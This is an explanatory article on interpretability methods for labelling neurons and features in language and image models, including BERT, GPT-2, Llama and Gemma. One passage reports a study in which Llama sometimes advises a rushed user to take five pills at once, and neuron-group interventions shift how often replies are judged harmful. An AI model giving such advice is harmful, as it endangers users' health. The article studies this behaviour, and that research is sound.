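Some scoring methods use simpler questions. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) describes *fuzzing*, in which a model reads a passage with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens are instances of the label.

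OpenAI used GPT-4 to write descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2, but acknowledged that they were worse than human-written ones. The research group EleutherAI later estimated that labelling 1.5 million features of GPT-2 with an open model would cost about \$1,300, compared with about \$200,000 by earlier methods.

### One neuron with three meanings

A label depends on which texts the researcher collects. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examined BERT, an older language model that represents a sentence as 768 numbers, to find which sentences gave number 221 its highest values. The top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date. Those from novels were about people taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of something.

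The researchers found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four collections of text, though each collection alone would have led to a confident label.

The researchers also tried random directions in the 768-dimensional space. Two annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing how each set was chosen. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% for random directions and 14% for random sentences. A clear pattern in the top examples is therefore weak evidence that the network uses a unit to represent that pattern.

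Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's embedding space. BERT places similar sentences close together, and each collection of sentences occupies its own region. The sentences from one collection that lie furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be close together and to resemble each other.

Some directions did have a consistent meaning. For 27% of neuron-word pairs in the novels, the word became steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activation rose. Only 7.4% of pairs showed this pattern in both the novels and one of the Wikipedia collections. These "neurons" are coordinates of BERT's final vector, so the result may not apply equally to neurons inside an MLP. But testing a label on several kinds of text is a remedy that works for any unit.

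### Labels that fit only the strongest activations

Even with a good collection of inputs, the strongest activations can be misleading. Suppose the neuron from the earlier example, which responds to dog faces and half as strongly to car wheels, has an activation of 10 on two photographs of dog faces, 5 on 20 of car wheels, and 0 on 78 others. The label "dog faces" fits both of the top two images, but its correlation with all 100 activations is only 0.53. The label "car wheels" has a correlation of 0.81, although neither of the top two images shows a wheel.

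Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, point out that earlier studies usually showed human raters only the top images. They instead measured the correlation over all images, which would normally cost about \$600 per label because people would have to check every image for the concept. They cut the cost of the whole study from an estimated \$108,000 to \$720, mainly by choosing the most informative images and correcting for the uneven selection.

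Online workers checked labels from five automatic methods for 100 neurons in each of two image classifiers. Average correlations ranged from 0.12 to 0.19. The best method was the only one designed to describe the whole range of activations. Two recent methods based on large language models did no better than some simpler ones. Oikarinen and colleagues suspect that these methods focus on the strongest activations and produce labels that are too specific, but did not test this separately.

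Rating errors may also have lowered the scores. The workers were wrong about 13% of the time, which matters especially for rare concepts. If 10 out of 10,000 images show a lizard, workers with this error rate would report lizards in about 1,300 images that have none.

GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 neurons had similar problems. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) examined the 0.6% of neurons that were best explained according to GPT-4's own scores. When the labels predicted that a neuron would be active, they were right 64% of the time. The paper also intervened on neurons to test whether they carried the labelled concept to later parts of the model, and it reports "little to no causal efficacy".

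A neuron may also need more than one label. A single description of a polysemantic neuron tends to be vague, so *NeuronScope* (2026) groups the examples that activate it most strongly by meaning and describes each group.

### Labelling what a node does to the output

*ADAG*, the pipeline from the researchers who drew the neuron graphs of Llama 3.1 8B, bases its labels on a node's causes and effects. For a neuron with activation $v$, it calculates two lists of numbers:

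$$\text{input}_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial v}{\partial x_i} \qquad \text{output}_j = v \cdot \frac{\partial \ell_j}{\partial v}$$

The first list shows how much each earlier token $x_i$ contributed to the activation. The second shows how much the neuron contributed to the logit $\ell_j$ of each likely next token. One reason for the change is that nearby tokens often do not explain a neuron's activation. In the experiments, the eight preceding tokens were enough to explain it only in the first three layers.

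The pipeline groups neurons that are similar in both lists. It sets negative similarities to zero, then combines the two similarities $a$ and $b$ as $2ab/(a+b)$. Suppose two neurons both respond to "Dallas" and have an input similarity of 0.9. One raises the score of "Austin" and the other lowers it, so their output similarity is −0.7. Their combined similarity is 0, whereas a simple average of 0.9 and −0.7 would be 0.1.

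The researchers compared the language models' labels with an expert's on eight hand-picked groups from the Dallas question. The expert saw the same evidence as the models, and a model scored both sets of labels by how well they predicted the numbers. For inputs, the expert averaged 0.78 and the models 0.77. For outputs, the expert averaged 0.65 and the models 0.81. But the models' scores came from the best of 20 attempts at each label, and the test rewards wording that another model can use.

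Interventions provide better evidence. Llama normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Switching off a group labelled "capital city first token" made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4%. Switching off "Dallas Texas" reduced "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Most other groups had little effect when switched off alone.

The harder test involved a user who is in a hurry, has five leftover pills and complains about "ridiculous advice". Llama sometimes recommends taking all five at once. The researchers divided the neurons into 20 groups and changed one group at a time. The table shows how often another language model judged the reply harmful when each of five groups was changed. With no change, it judged the reply harmful 28% of the time.

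| Group's label | Switched off | Doubled |
|---|---|---|
| pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| urgent medication reminders | 0% | 52% |
| medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |

The first label succeeds because a reader would expect more harmful replies without the group. The fourth, "medication safety deflection", is much less useful because it can be read two ways. Switching that group off eliminated the harmful replies, which fits if the label means turning away from safety but not if it means turning away dangerous requests. The last label is misleading on its most natural reading, since removing the "unsafe" framing doubled the share of harmful replies.

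The third group's label suggests a specific role in medicine reminders, but the researchers think the group helps the model follow instructions in general. The pipeline found groups that strongly affect the model's behaviour, but a reader with only the labels would have predicted some of the effects wrongly.

### Grouping nodes by their descriptions

Patel and colleagues tried a simpler method on Gemma-2-2B. GPT-5 mini describes each transcoder feature using five passages and the tokens the feature promotes, then sorts the descriptions into named groups. Processing a graph of about 80 nodes this way costs 3 to 6 cents, and one of about 585 nodes costs 61 cents.

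The researchers compared the pipeline's automatic groups of features with human-made groups on 15 graphs. A model wrote a description of every group, and in one test a model had to pick out, from ten features, the one that belonged to the group. It succeeded for 67% of the human groups and for 81% of the automatic ones when the pipeline sorted only the top 50 features. In a test that used passages of text, both kinds of group scored about 82%.

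This comparison favours the automatic groups, because GPT-5 mini formed them from the feature descriptions and the first test measures whether those same descriptions fit together. People may group features for other reasons, such as their place in the graph. Only models judged the human and automatic groupings.

The researchers also tested the pipeline on 100 questions like the one about Dallas, and it found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of them. Suppressing this group lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling its activation raised it, so the group matters in the model as well as in the drawing. When the researchers ran the pipeline on MLP neurons instead, it could place only 22% of them in groups, compared with 60% of transcoder features. For a question about Vermont, the neuron version had no "Vermont" group. This supports the view that neurons are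 harder to label than features, even where their circuits are equally small.

The most revealing test used about 200 addition problems. A judge model found that only 12 of 1,885 group names described a step in the arithmetic. Most referred to digits or symbols in the question. On a sample of these graphs, a model still picked the right group member 87% of the time. The groups were coherent, but a reader would not have learned from them how the model adds.

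### Labels from purpose-written prompts

*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) labels features by testing them on a few new prompts related to the original. One feature in the Dallas graph is better labelled "say capital" than as a detector of the verb "is", the word on which it is most active. On the new prompts, it was also active on "the" and "as", always just before the word "capital". A language model writes the new prompts, but fixed rules assign the labels, so a researcher can trace each label to the measurement behind it.

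They tested the groups by trying to change one answer into another. To turn Indianapolis into Saint Paul, for example, they suppressed the features for Indiana and amplified those for Minnesota. They compared this with doing the same to random features from the same layers, and to the features with the most influence in the graph.

| Questions about | Labelled groups | Random features | Most influential features |
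|---|---|---|---|
| US state capitals | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Characters in books | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founders of companies | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Painters | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The percentages measure how often the new answer appeared. For each pair, the researchers tried several combinations of groups and strengths and counted only the best result, though they also searched for the best strength in the control experiments. The labels clearly identify useful features, at least for capitals and books. But the groups include features that directly promote the answer. Amplifying "say Austin" can produce "Austin" without any reasoning about Texas, so a successful swap does not confirm the path drawn between the groups.

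The comparison with human labels covers only swaps to Austin from the other 49 states. The automatic groups succeeded in 40 of these swaps and the human groups in 38. Human labels existed only for the Dallas graph, so both versions used automatic labels for the state being replaced. The automatic method put 458 features into eight groups, while the human annotation put 21 features into five. The automatic graph accounts for more of the computation, but each of its labels covers far more features.

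### When the reader is a model

A graph with hundreds of nodes overwhelms most people, but a language model can go through it for less than a dollar. Patel and colleagues had a model rate 1,000 graphs of sentences from Wikipedia, then read ten of them and found two interesting. In one, Gemma continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Features for rivers were already active, although the prompt did not mention water, and a longer continuation named the Flathead River. The researchers suggest that Gemma was planning ahead. A search like this is a good way to find hypotheses, but it cannot show how many interesting graphs the rating model missed.

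When language models write the labels, a person sees less of the evidence. In *ADAG*, one model describes a group's inputs, another describes its outputs, and a third condenses both into a short label. The descriptions are based on numbers already averaged over the neurons in the group. Readers of the final graph have to trust a summary of summaries, and a mistake at any stage may not be visible in the wording.

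A language model's labels can also come from the prompt rather than the graph. Patel and colleagues give the grouping model the original prompt and Gemma's three most likely answers. Any capable model can infer from "the capital of the state containing Dallas" that Texas should appear in the graph. Patel and colleagues instruct the model to take names only from the feature descriptions, but what it infers from the prompt may still influence how it sorts unclear cases. Attaching the wrong prompt to a graph would show how much of the labelling comes from the graph itself.

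Using a different model as the judge is only a partial safeguard, because both models may miss the same things. Patel and colleagues tried three judges from different companies, and the overall ranking hardly changed. Interventions avoid this problem, and they can also test the labels if a person writes down what each label predicts before seeing the result. For the pills, this would have exposed the ambiguous label immediately.

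### Descriptions without a graph

Another approach puts activations into words without drawing connections. Oikarinen and colleagues tested a simple version, Linear Explanations, which describes a neuron as a weighted list of concepts, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat. This example predicts a stronger response to dogs than to cats, so it covers weaker activations that a single label would miss. In one image classifier, descriptions with a single concept had an average correlation of 0.30 with the neurons' activations. Allowing more concepts raised the average correlation to 0.35, using just under two concepts per neuron on average. An image model, rather than a person, judged which concepts each picture contained.

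*ADAG* also points to researchers who train language models to translate another model's internal representations directly into natural language. A person could then ask about an activation without first choosing nodes or reading hundreds of labels. For the Dallas question, the translation might show that the model represents Texas at a certain token. To establish that this information leads to the answer "Austin", researchers would still have to change the activation and see whether the answer changes.
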